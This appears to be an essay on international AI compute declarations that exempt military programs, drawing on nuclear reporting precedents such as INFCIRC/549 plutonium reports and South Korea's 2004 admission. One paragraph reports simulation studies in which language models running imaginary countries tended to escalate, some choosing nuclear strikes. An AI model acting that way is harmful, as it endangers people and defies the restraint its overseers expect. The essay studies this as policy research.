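# What AI self-reporting is worth when military development stays undisclosed

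## What a partial declaration covers and what it leaves out

A declaration is a formal report that a state makes, under an international agreement, about its own facilities, materials or activities. States already file declarations on nuclear material, chemical plants, biological research and greenhouse gas emissions, and researchers have proposed the same for advanced AI. Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of specialized chips, so a state could count and report its compute, meaning these chips and the processing they perform. Such reports would probably exclude armed forces and intelligence agencies, as many AI laws already do through national security exemptions. A declaration that leaves out a class of activity is a partial declaration. No AI agreement of this kind is in force, so any estimate of how useful partial declarations would be has to rest on the design of such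 agreements and the record in other fields.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to report once a year the number of high-end AI chips on their territory and every training run that uses at least 5,000 of those chips for two months or longer. Neither has to report the chips or training runs of its armed forces and intelligence agencies. In the first year, A declares 900,000 chips at fourteen sites and six training runs. (The numbers are invented.) If the declaration is accurate, B now knows a good deal about A's AI companies but has learned nothing directly about A's armed forces.

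### How a declaration system works

An agreement first has to specify who must report, what they must report, above what size and how often. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at the research organization RAND, sets out a detailed scheme. Under this scheme, organizations that own or use large amounts of compute, mainly AI companies and cloud providers, must report, and a government that joins the agreement can bind the companies on its territory. The paper loosely sets the threshold at thousands of high-end chips running for several months and leaves the exact figure to policymakers. It notes that the threshold could be much higher, up to hundreds of thousands of chips, because the largest developers were already near that scale in early 2025.

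Baker and colleagues separate declarations of ownership (which clusters of chips an organization has) from declarations of use (what it ran on them). Declarations of use are far more sensitive. A full one would contain the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and anyone who copied them could run the model. Companies would therefore submit this material only through technology that lets a checker run agreed tests on it without taking a copy. Declarations of ownership reveal less. A list of data centers might help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk. The agreement between A and B covers ownership, but on use it covers only whether large training runs took place and how large they were.

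The rival government or a third party, such as an international agency, then reviews the report. The reviewer has to establish that the declaration is correct, meaning that what the state declared is true, and complete, meaning that the state declared everything it had to. If A reports that a run used 10,000 chips when it used 30,000, its declaration is incorrect. If A carried out seven large runs and reported six of them accurately, its declaration is correct but incomplete. Completeness is usually harder to check, since the reviewer must look for something without knowing where it is or whether it exists. Baker and colleagues expect that states could start to check declarations through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work with little preparation. They also expect that a determined state could probably get around monitoring built into or attached to the chips until engineers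 have done a good deal more research.

Follow-up depends on what the review finds. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly burdensome responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks at a particular point, a temporary halt to a cluster, and a partial penalty. After a serious violation, the other parties might impose sanctions or export controls, or stop complying themselves. The body that detects a violation need not be the one that punishes it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, reports apparent violations mainly to the UN Security Council and leaves enforcement to states. Because a state may also refuse to answer, an agreement can define refusal as a violation in its own right.

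### What a military exemption does to the checks

Baker and colleagues propose to verify that all large-scale uses of compute follow the rules by checking that the declared uses comply and that there are no undeclared ones. Checking the declared uses means confirming that the company did the training it claims and that the resulting model meets the rules' requirements, such as passing a safety test. Checking for undeclared uses means looking for unreported work on declared clusters and for clusters the state never declared. A cheat has to evade only one of these checks and will pick the weakest, so the system's overall chance of detecting cheating is roughly that of its weakest check.

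A military exemption leaves the checks on declared uses unchanged, but it makes violations harder to identify among undeclared uses. Some of A's commercial data centers may rent capacity to its army. If B's reviewers find that one of them did more work than the reports account for, they cannot tell whether the surplus was a hidden commercial run or an exempt military one. Similarly, an undeclared cluster would violate a full agreement but may be lawful under the agreement between A and B. B can therefore no longer conclude that all large-scale AI in A complies, only that all of it does except whatever A counts as military.

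The exemption explains only part of what B doesn't know, because the 5,000-chip threshold also leaves out smaller military models. Baker and colleagues list limits on military models among the rules that their methods might verify, but they add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. A model that recognizes targets for a drone might never need 5,000 chips. If A and B scrapped the exemption tomorrow and kept the threshold, the army would have to report its largest models, but much of its other AI would stay unreported.

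### Exempted, acknowledged and concealed programs

People who object that military AI would stay secret may have quite different situations in mind, and the arguments about partial declarations depend on which one they mean.

An exempted program is one that the agreement does not require the state to report. Suppose A's air force uses 20,000 chips at an air base to train a model to read satellite photographs, and tells nobody. B may find out and dislike it, but B can't accuse A of a violation because the agreement allowed A to keep the program secret. Any defense of declarations that relies on catching violators therefore doesn't apply to exempted programs.

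In an acknowledged program, the state reports the program's existence or size and keeps its content secret. For example, A might add one line to its declaration saying that its defense ministry has 60,000 chips at three sites. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is a similar case today, though outside any treaty. Its name and even photographs of its interface are public, but its operations are largely secret. A's declaration would tell B roughly how large the program is, which is useful if the number is right. If the agreement requires A to report the number, understating it is a violation, but to detect this B would need some way to count chips at sites it cannot enter. If A volunteered the number, understating it would be a false statement but perhaps not a violation.

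A concealed program is one that a state hides even though the agreement requires the state to report it. Suppose a commercial laboratory in state A trains a large general-purpose model on 20,000 chips in a converted warehouse, and A's government knowingly leaves the chips and the training run out of its declaration. The omission breaches the agreement, so evidence of the warehouse and of who runs it is evidence of a breach, and the follow-up procedure can act on it.

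From outside, the air base and the warehouse may look much alike, with guards, a heavy power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. They differ in ownership and purpose, which a satellite photograph doesn't show. When B asks about the warehouse, A can therefore easily reply that it is military. Whether that exempts it from the declaration depends on the agreement's definitions. A narrow exemption covers only AI built under a state's direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. All other AI counts as civilian and must be declared, including a commercial model that an army later buys. A loose exemption for anything with a military use would allow A to withhold almost any general-purpose model it liked. Very few programs would then count as concealed, because A would have to declare so little.

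### Residual value

The residual value of partial declarations is how much better off the parties are with them than with none, and it can be negative. If B concludes from A's orderly civilian reports that A is showing restraint, but A's army is not, B might have been safer receiving no reports and remaining suspicious.

Partial reports can also be compared with the fuller agreement that A and B might have reached if they hadn't settled for a partial one, but that is a separate question. The reports omit the most dangerous programs, which is a good reason to prefer a full agreement, but it doesn't give us any reason to think that partial reports are worse than no reports.

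If no reporting has a value of zero, partial declarations have a residual value *R*, and full declarations, which include military programs, have a value *F*. If A and B hold out for the full agreement, they get it with probability *p* and otherwise get nothing, so holding out is worth *pF*. If they accept the partial agreement, they get *R* plus a chance *q* of later moving to the full one, so accepting is worth *R* + *q*(*F* − *R*). With *F* = 100, *R* = 30 and *q* = 0, the partial agreement is better if *p* is below 30%. If *q* is 20%, the partial agreement is worth 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 44, and holding out is better only if *p* is above 44%.

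Nobody can measure these quantities, and the sum leaves out the harm done by waiting while both states keep buying chips. It still helps locate disagreements. Disputes over whether civilian reports reveal anything, or whether they mislead, are about *R*. Disputes over whether reporting builds habits of disclosure, or whether an exemption makes military secrecy respectable, are largely about *q*.

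At the end of 2026, *p* looks small. The title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) gives the two presidents' public positions on 19 November. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation unlikely soon, because both countries treat AI as a field of economic and military competition. If they are right, the realistic alternative to partial declarations is, for now, no declarations, so that comparison deserves the most attention.

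### What current arrangements ask for

Several recent arrangements involve some kind of disclosure about AI. None is a system of declarations between states.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement that President Donald Trump signed with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The resulting reports go to the company's own directors. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding",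 according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". Neither account mentions military AI. In the case above, the accord would give A's companies a form of internal review, but B would receive no reports from it.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. Its preamble explicitly limits the resolution and the activities of both bodies to "the non-military domain". The limit on the bodies' activities was added during the negotiations. A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited only the resolution itself, which was not to cover the "development or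 use" of AI for military purposes. The UN addresses military AI on a separate track, through the General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which does not cover civilian AI.

States do not have to declare even their civilian AI to the panel or the Dialogue. The panel synthesizes existing research in one summary report a year, and the Dialogue is a meeting of up to two days. The resolution requires candidates for the panel to disclose conflicts of interest, but it does not require governments to disclose anything about their AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the seven domains covered in the panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026. One combines security with environmental effects, and none is military AI. The report is therefore not a survey of all the world's AI, as the preamble indicates.

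Britain's proposal comes closer to a reporting duty. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it. One would require developers to be open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public learn of the risks. Another would let independent experts check how developers manage those risks. The other two cover human control of AI and its use for good ends. The announcement doesn't mention military AI or define "developers", so it is unclear whether a defense ministry that trains its own models would count as one. The compact is still a proposal and has no text. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that it needs the United States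 and China on board.

Those two countries are the closest real counterparts of A and B. Their presidents ended a September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). The governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing it as a plan (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). Such a channel would carry news of particular events, whereas a declaration is an inventory due on a fixed date whether or not anything has gone wrong, and a rival can compare one year's with the next. The summit also kept military matters apart from the AI channel. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) lists faster work on military crisis communications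 as a separate item.

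## What reports on civilian AI reveal by themselves

A's yearly declarations may benefit B even if they reveal nothing about A's armed forces, because A's companies can also build AI that harms people in B. This argument assumes that much of the dangerous development is civilian, that reports make it visible, and that visibility lowers the risk whatever armies do.

Some numbers, again invented, make the words "whatever armies do" easier to judge. Suppose that over ten years there is a 4% chance that AI from one of A's companies causes a disaster in B, and a separate 6% chance that A's military AI does. The chance of at least one disaster is then 9.8%. If reporting halves the civilian risk, the total falls to 7.9%. If the military risk were 50%, the same reports would still lower the total, but only from 52% to 51%. The benefit disappears only if reporting raises the military risk, for instance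 because companies move work into the exempt sector. If the military risk started at 6%, a rise to 7.9% would cancel the benefit.

Reports on civilian AI lower the risk only if somebody acts on them. A regulator in A might hold back a model that did badly in tests, or companies in B might fix a fault in their own models after reading about an accident in A. The agreement between A and B covers only chips, sites and large training runs, so B would see how fast A's industry was growing but not what faults its models had. The case for reporting on civilian AI is much stronger when declarations include test results and incidents.

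### Three reasons to start with civilian AI

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that states should regulate civilian AI first. They propose an international organization that would certify whether a state's AI regulation meets minimum standards. Other states could then refuse goods that incorporate AI from uncertified states. The scheme concerns regulation, but the reasons for starting with civilian AI apply to declarations too. Trager and colleagues also call military AI regulation urgent and want states to pursue it in parallel. They leave it out of the scheme because they expect it to need a distinct approach, as Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*.

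They begin by noting that companies lead the field, "at least for now", and they expect serious risks to appear there first. In 2022, US firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion, and industry produced the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge models. Those figures are old, but companies still lead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's observation that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI. In September 2026, President Trump obtained safety commitments on advanced AI from six companies. Outsiders can't rule out that some secret program is ahead of the commercial laboratories, but the argument depends only on much of the dangerous development being civilian, and that premise looks as sound as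 it did in 2023.

Trager and colleagues also thought civilian regulation was feasible, because all the leading AI states were discussing domestic rules and Britain was about to host a global summit on AI safety. Of their arguments, the feasibility argument has held up worst. None of the arrangements of 2025 and 2026 obliges states to report even their civilian AI to one another, and states have yet to show they would accept such a duty.

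Their remaining reason is that arms control is slow and often fails, so civilian rules shouldn't have to wait for it. Events since then support them. The New START treaty, which limited how many nuclear warheads the United States and Russia could deploy, lapsed in February 2026. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that inspectors still have no working means of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, decades after states concluded it. The difficulty of arms control shows that holding out for full declarations would probably fail, but not that reports on civilian AI are worth having, which depends on what they contain.

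### Military systems built on commercial models

Trager and colleagues make a further claim that would raise the value of civilian reports considerably. Civilian technology and supply chains underlie most military technology, they argue, so civilian regulation can indirectly influence the safety and reliability of military AI. At the very least, they expect civilian rules to become a de facto standard for armies. (They also see civilian rules as practice for military ones, which is an argument about habits and comes later.)

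Military AI does depend on civilian technology. Defense contractors already build software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Several have partnered with the companies that make the most advanced models. Help Net Security lists Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. Fujimoto and Benz think these partnerships will probably bring frontier models into current military tools, and they expect military AI to have the same weaknesses as any other AI.

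One of those weaknesses has already appeared in commercial models. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues put five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of imaginary countries. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later study by Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in twelve newer models. These were simulations with models that companies have since replaced, so they are weak evidence about any system an army uses today. But they show that researchers can look for a fault of great military importance without access to secret information. If civilian rules required such a test and the company fixed the fault, an army that bought the model would get the fix too.

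A military version of a civilian model might not keep the properties that civilian rules required. Trager and colleagues warn that systems built on top of a large model can transform its capabilities and so need regulation too. An army can also retrain the model or ask the company for a version without the usual restrictions. How much of the civilian rule survives probably depends on whether the army wants the same thing as the regulator. Neither wants a model that invents facts, misreads instructions or is easy to hack. But a civilian regulator may want a model that refuses to help plan an attack, while an army may be buying it for that purpose. So civilian rules are more likely to make military AI reliable than restrained.

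The prediction about a de facto standard is harder to assess. Trager and colleagues base it on the general point about supply chains and give no example of an army that has adopted a civilian AI standard. Even if an army adopted one, B would have trouble confirming it, because the exemption covers the evidence.

The paper also defines "civilian" in two ways. In one place it separates civilian from military AI by how people use the AI, and in another by whether a state built it for military or similar purposes. A commercial model inside a targeting system is military under the first definition and civilian under the second. The indirect influence works best under the second, because the company then has to report the model no matter who buys it.

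### What a report on the base model leaves out

Suppose one of A's six declared training runs used 40,000 chips over three months to produce a general-purpose model, and the agreement also required reports of test results and incidents. B would learn several useful things about the base model, the version the company made before anyone adapted it.

The scale of the run would give B a rough idea of how capable the model is, because capability has risen fairly reliably with the amount of computing and data. But better algorithms can sharply reduce the computing that a given level of capability requires, so a run on 40,000 chips should produce a better model in 2028 than in 2026. Test results are more direct evidence of capability. If the model broke into a well-defended test network, B would know that A's army could probably get a tool that does the same. Incident reports would describe what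 went wrong in ordinary use, such as a model deleting a customer's records while trying to tidy them, and B's companies could check their own models for the same problem.

Now suppose A's army buys a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on intercepted radio traffic. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, more specialized dataset. The army's run takes 300 chips and two weeks, far below the reporting threshold, and the work would be exempt at any size. The army then connects the model to the software that assigns targets to its artillery. The army's rules require an officer to approve every target but allow ten seconds for each approval.

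B would hear about none of this. The fine-tuning may have removed the model's refusals or made it worse at tasks it used to do well, so the company's test results no longer describe it. Now that the model is connected to artillery, its mistakes can kill people, and the ten-second rule largely determines whether anyone catches them first. Even a copy of the army's model would leave B uncertain because, as Help Net Security notes, a model's weights and code don't show whether it will escalate a conflict.

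B can therefore infer from a report on the base model that A's army can probably have at least the capabilities of A's best declared commercial model, and B should plan for that. The report does not show how much more the army has, and it is nearly useless as evidence of how the army behaves.

### The civil plutonium reports

States have had a similar arrangement for plutonium for almost thirty years. Nuclear reactors produce plutonium, and a chemical process called reprocessing separates it from the spent fuel. Separated plutonium can go into new reactor fuel or into a bomb. In December 1992 the IAEA began meeting with the countries that held the most civil plutonium. They were worried about their growing civil stocks and about the material that would come out of dismantled weapons. Nine of them agreed on guidelines in late 1997: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Belgium,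 Germany, Japan and Switzerland. The guidelines are in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998), usually called by its document number, INFCIRC/549.

The guidelines cover separated plutonium in peaceful use and military plutonium that a government has decided it no longer needs for defense. They exclude all other military plutonium. They also exclude highly enriched uranium, the other main material for bombs, although Britain, France and Germany report theirs anyway. Each state publishes its holdings once a year, rounded to 100 kilograms. Eight of the nine states also agreed to estimate the plutonium still in their spent fuel. China agreed only to publish its holdings and occasional statements of its strategy.

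The IAEA circulates these reports, but international inspectors cover less than half of the material. States declared about 379 tonnes for the end of 2024, of which about 146 were under IAEA or European safeguards, according to *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an expert group. Readers have to rely on the states' own figures for the other 232 tonnes.

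Analysts still learned a lot from the reports. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington, reviewed the first decade of them in the 2010 revision of its paper *Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (INFCIRC/549)* (2004). ISIS found 256 tonnes of civil plutonium at the end of 2008, 95 tonnes more than in 1996. The guidelines ask states to bear in mind the importance of balancing supply and demand, and the reports let anyone see that they weren't doing so. The reports also showed that about 57 tonnes belonged to countries other than the ones storing it, nearly all of it in France and Britain.

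Readers can also check one state's report against another's. Japan reported owning 35.8 tonnes of civil plutonium abroad at the end of 2024. Britain and France reported holding 24.1 and 14.5 tonnes for foreign owners, together enough to account for Japan's figure. The review found gaps in the reporting. Germany never reported what it owned abroad, apparently because it had no central accounts, and five other countries with civil plutonium, including India and Italy, did not take part.

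These reports covered only civil plutonium. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world had about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, with about 140 tonnes of it in weapons or available for them. The reports account for roughly two thirds of that total and none of the 140 tonnes. They are a good source on how much plutonium could one day go missing from civil programs, but not on how many bombs any country has.

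### How others read China's silence

China's plutonium reports were patchy from the start. It filed nothing for 1997 or 1999, and in its other reports for years up to 2007 it declared no separated plutonium. The IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017) contains China's last report, sent in September 2017, which listed 40.9 kilograms of separated plutonium at the end of 2016, roughly the amount in a dozen warheads. By March 2026 China had filed nothing for any year from 2017 to 2024. The United States filed no report for 2023 but did file one for 2024.

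The reports stopped just when they would have become more informative. After 2015 China began building two reprocessing plants in the Gansu desert, and it has since built two breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume, at Xiapu on the coast. Once running, these reactors will restore China's ability to produce weapons-grade plutonium, according to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025).

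Without official figures, outsiders have to rely on partial evidence. Zhang (2026), in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*, concludes from Chinese sources that the second reactor probably began trial operation in the fall of 2026. Thermal images of the site fit that conclusion but can't confirm it, because the two reactors release their cooling water through the same outlet. Zhang (2026), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, also had to estimate the country's enrichment capacity from satellite images and Chinese sources, but China's silence on plutonium didn't cause that gap, since states were never asked to report that figure under INFCIRC/549.

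American officials took the halt in reporting as a bad sign. In November 2022, according to Asia Business Daily, a Defense Department official complained of a lack of transparency and said that China should use IAEA reporting, among other means, to show that it did not intend to turn the new facilities to military use. Christopher Ford, a former US official, had already called the civil program a potential "breakout" capability in *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile* (2021), meaning that China could redirect the plutonium and expand its arsenal very quickly.

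Outside estimates had China's arsenal growing from 350 to 500 warheads between 2022 and 2024, while its estimated military plutonium stayed at 2.9 tonnes. The new warheads should have used 450 to 600 kilograms. *Analyzing China's Plutonium Holdings* (Kobayashi, 2025) offers three possible explanations: the plutonium estimates are out of date, the difference falls within their margin of error, or China has diverted civil plutonium. China stopped reporting its civil plutonium without giving a specific reason, and Kobayashi holds it partly responsible for the suspicion of diversion.

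There are good reasons to doubt the diversion, though. China told the IAEA in 1988 that it would use imported nuclear material and equipment only for peaceful purposes, and the breeder reactors run on Russian fuel. According to IPFM, the use of Russian fuel and technology rules out military use of what the reactors produce. China may not have needed the material either. Hibbs (2021) calculated in *China's Nuclear Forces* that China could double its arsenal, which the Pentagon then estimated in the low 200s of warheads, with the plutonium it already had.

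China holds that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's circumstances, a general position that its Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). A state with this view might stop reporting without having anything in particular to hide. The silence fits that explanation about as well as it fits a plan to build bombs, so silence alone is weak evidence of either.

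The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, estimates that if China disregarded the political risks, it could make about 100 warheads a year from civil plutonium in the 2020s and about 200 a year from 2030. The lack of reports left this worst case open, since an honest annual figure for separated civil plutonium would have limited how much of the estimate anyone had to take seriously. This seems to me the best evidence in this record for reports that leave out the military, because they would have answered a question about weapons without disclosing anything about weapons.

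### When one cluster serves both sectors

One objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the label "civilian" means very little. The label didn't mean much in the nuclear case either. Hibbs points out that the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation has long produced nuclear material for both power stations and weapons, and that staff may move between the two sides. Hibbs judged it "plausible, though not necessarily likely" that the civil program would help the weapons program.

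A kilogram of plutonium can't be in a fuel store and a warhead at the same time, so if a state moves 40 kilograms to its weapons program, an honest civil account falls by 40 kilograms. A cluster of 60,000 AI chips, by contrast, can train a shopping assistant in March and a military model in April, and the declaration will show 60,000 chips in both months. The problem is worse with the models themselves, because an army can copy one and the company still has it.

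The 900,000 chips in A's declaration provide 10.8 million chip-months of work in a year. If the six declared training runs used 40,000 chips each for four months, they took up 960,000 chip-months, or about 9% of the total. The other 91% may have gone on answering customers' questions, small experiments or work for the army, and B can't tell which. So the objection is right about use, since B can't conclude that a cluster is doing peaceful work from the fact that A lists it as civilian.

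Dual use undermines the chip count much less, and in one respect it makes the civilian report more informative about A's military potential. If any large cluster can serve the army, B can learn from a list of fourteen sites and 900,000 chips what the army could use in a crisis, without A having to admit to any military program. The chips can't do two jobs at once, so a very large shift to military work would eventually delay or shrink the declared training runs. But 91% of the capacity is outside those runs, so the army could take a lot of it before that happened. B also needs the shared clusters to stay on the list. If the exemption covers any site that does some military work, A can remove a data center from its declaration by renting a few racks to the army.

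## When concealment becomes a documented violation

The case for civilian reports has so far assumed that A fills them in honestly, but there is also an argument for declarations when A doesn't. If A signs a declaration that omits something it had to declare, it has made a false statement to the other parties. B can prove this by showing that the omitted item exists, without proving what A wanted it for.

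A's government left the converted warehouse, with its 20,000 chips, out of its declaration. Without an agreement, B could publish photographs of the building, and A could answer that it owes nobody a list of its data centers. Under the agreement, B can show the photographs alongside A's signed list of fourteen sites. Other countries can then see that the list omits a site, whatever A intended. A may reply, perhaps truthfully, that the omission was an oversight, but it still has to correct the list.

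### The duty to report

The argument holds only if A had a duty to report the warehouse. A had no duty to report the chips at its air base, so photographs of the base would not show a breach. The argument therefore does not apply to exempted programs.

The exemption also complicates the case of the warehouse. If A replies that the building is military, B has to show who controls it and whom the model is for. That is partly a question about purpose, which the argument was meant to avoid. Ownership and contracts leave records, but B will need more than a photograph. (A duty to notify the other parties whenever a state uses the exemption would help more, and comes up later.)

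Someone must also have the power to impose a duty to report. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses. One is the physical inventory listing, which itemizes all the nuclear material at a facility. Its counterpart would list the chips, servers, memory, networking hardware and cooling systems in a data center. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve for now because it needs a central body that can demand the lists. Voluntary reporting looks more feasible to Krawec, who suggests that companies might publish incident reports or the results of attempts to break their own models. But a company that leaves an incident out of a voluntary report has usually broken no rule, so voluntary reporting is less useful for catching violators.

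### Procedural and substantive violations

A procedural violation breaks the rules on reporting and checking, such as by filing a false report, failing to report or refusing to let inspectors in. A substantive violation is the activity that the agreement exists to prevent, which under nuclear safeguards would be diverting material to a bomb. The agreement between A and B forbids no AI activity, so any breach of it would be procedural. If the two states later banned the release of large models that had not passed a safety test, releasing such a model would be a substantive violation.

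To prove that A filed a false report, B has to establish that the rules covered the warehouse, that the chips were there when A signed, and that the report doesn't mention them. B can establish the last point from the report itself, and much of the first from the text of the agreement. To prove a substantive violation, B would usually have to know what the chips did. Twenty thousand unlisted chips might have been used to train a forbidden model or to process customers' queries all year, and the two uses look the same from outside.

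Refusal is easier still to prove, because inspectors witness it themselves. But a state with a forbidden program could then refuse every inspection and accept the lesser charge of non-cooperation. Baker and colleagues point out that the other parties could presume a substantive violation when a state won't cooperate, citing nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent. This presumption makes refusal less attractive, but the charge then depends on a guess about why the state refused, not just on the easily proved refusal. A state may keep inspectors out of a data center because it is hiding a forbidden model, or because it doesn't want foreigners near its companies' trade secrets.

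### When a state would correct its own record

A state may also reveal its own concealment. Suppose state A left something out of an earlier declaration and is deciding whether to admit it. Let *a* be the penalty for admitting it, *c* the penalty if others catch A first, and *p* the chance that they will. Admitting it is better for A if *a* is less than *p* × *c*. If *a* is 20, *c* is 100 and the chance of discovery is 30%, the expected penalty for staying silent is 30, so A should admit the omission. If the chance of discovery is only 15%, that expected penalty falls to 15 and A should stay silent.

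The reasoning comes from the economics of law enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to a model in which the authorities catch only some offenders. They identified two advantages: the authorities save money because they don't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people bear less risk because they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. Such self-reporting is common in environmental and safety regulation.

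Reducing the penalty for admission can weaken deterrence, though. Suppose a hidden program would be worth 25 to A. An expected penalty of 30 would deter A from starting it, but if A can take the benefit and then confess for a penalty of 20, it gains 5. A penalty of 29 for admission would remove that gain and still be slightly lower than the expected penalty for silence. Setting it that precisely requires everyone to agree on the chance of discovery, which rivals are unlikely to do.

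The calculation also changes if A wants to continue the program. Admission would normally end it, whereas silence ends it only if others find out. With the original numbers, A does better to stay silent if continuing the program is worth more than about 14. We should therefore expect states to be more willing to admit to work they have finished than to work they want to continue.

States, unlike factories, also have no regulator that can guarantee the penalty for confessing. State A would have to guess how State B and everyone else would react, and whether follow-up questions would reveal something worse.

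### South Korea's admission in 2004

South Korea, Syria and Iran have all had to answer for incomplete declarations. None of them could claim that the hidden work was exempt because it was military, so their cases are evidence only about concealed programs.

South Korea's duty to report its nuclear material began when its safeguards agreement took effect in November 1975. An Additional Protocol, which widens what a state must declare and where inspectors may go, followed in February 2004. In its first declaration under the protocol, filed on 23 August 2004, the government disclosed that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). They had made about 200 milligrams, enriched to 10% on average and to as much as 77%. The government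 said it had learned of the experiments only in June 2004.

By then the chance of discovery had been rising for years. In November 1997 inspectors found two particles containing plutonium in samples from a research reactor site in Seoul. South Korea acknowledged nothing when the IAEA raised the matter in 1999, and refused requests in 2002 and 2003 to visit its laser center. Further samples confirmed the plutonium in October 2003. In March 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had run a plutonium separation experiment in 1982. It also let inspectors into the laser center that month, but said they could not take samples until it filed its declaration.

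South Korea thus confessed to the laser work when the experiments were long over and inspectors were soon due to test for it, which is when the inequality predicts a confession. The government's explanation, that it had only just found out, fits the dates equally well. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* suggests that the scientists' research institute, by contrast, thought it could conceal the experiments because the amount of uranium was so small.

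South Korea's confession led to further disclosures. Inspectors arrived a week later and learned that the country had made about 154 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s without reporting it. When the IAEA asked about information it had found in open sources, South Korea disclosed another enrichment experiment, from 1979 to 1981.

The plutonium experiment also showed that an old declaration had been false. South Korea's physical inventory listing of 31 May 1982 placed a small fuel assembly in the core of the Seoul reactor, but scientists had taken the assembly apart and dissolved it that April and May to study how to separate the plutonium. In 2004 the listing was evidence of a breach, and the IAEA didn't have to decide whether anyone in Seoul had wanted a bomb or who had known about the experiment. According to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, South Korea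 has maintained that the scientists acted without the knowledge of high-level officials. Even if that is true, the state had still failed to report the experiment.

The consequences were mild. In November 2004, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, called the failures a matter of "serious concern" (IAEA, 2004). But it noted that the quantities were not significant and welcomed South Korea's cooperation. Its conclusion contains no finding of non-compliance and no referral to the UN Security Council.

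Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) contrasts this with the treatment of Iran, whose similar failures the IAEA reported on in the same week. South Korea had used 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium in its enrichment experiments, and Iran had used 8 kilograms. South Korea's cooperation probably explains part of the difference in treatment, and its alliance with the United States may explain some of the rest. If alliances do affect the consequences of admitting a violation, a state without powerful allies has less reason to admit one.

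### Syria's declaration of 2013

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid threatened airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The convention bans chemical weapons altogether, so Syria had to declare everything it had. It filed its declaration on 23 October with help from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance. The declaration listed 46 facilities at 26 locations and, according to the OPCW (2023), 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

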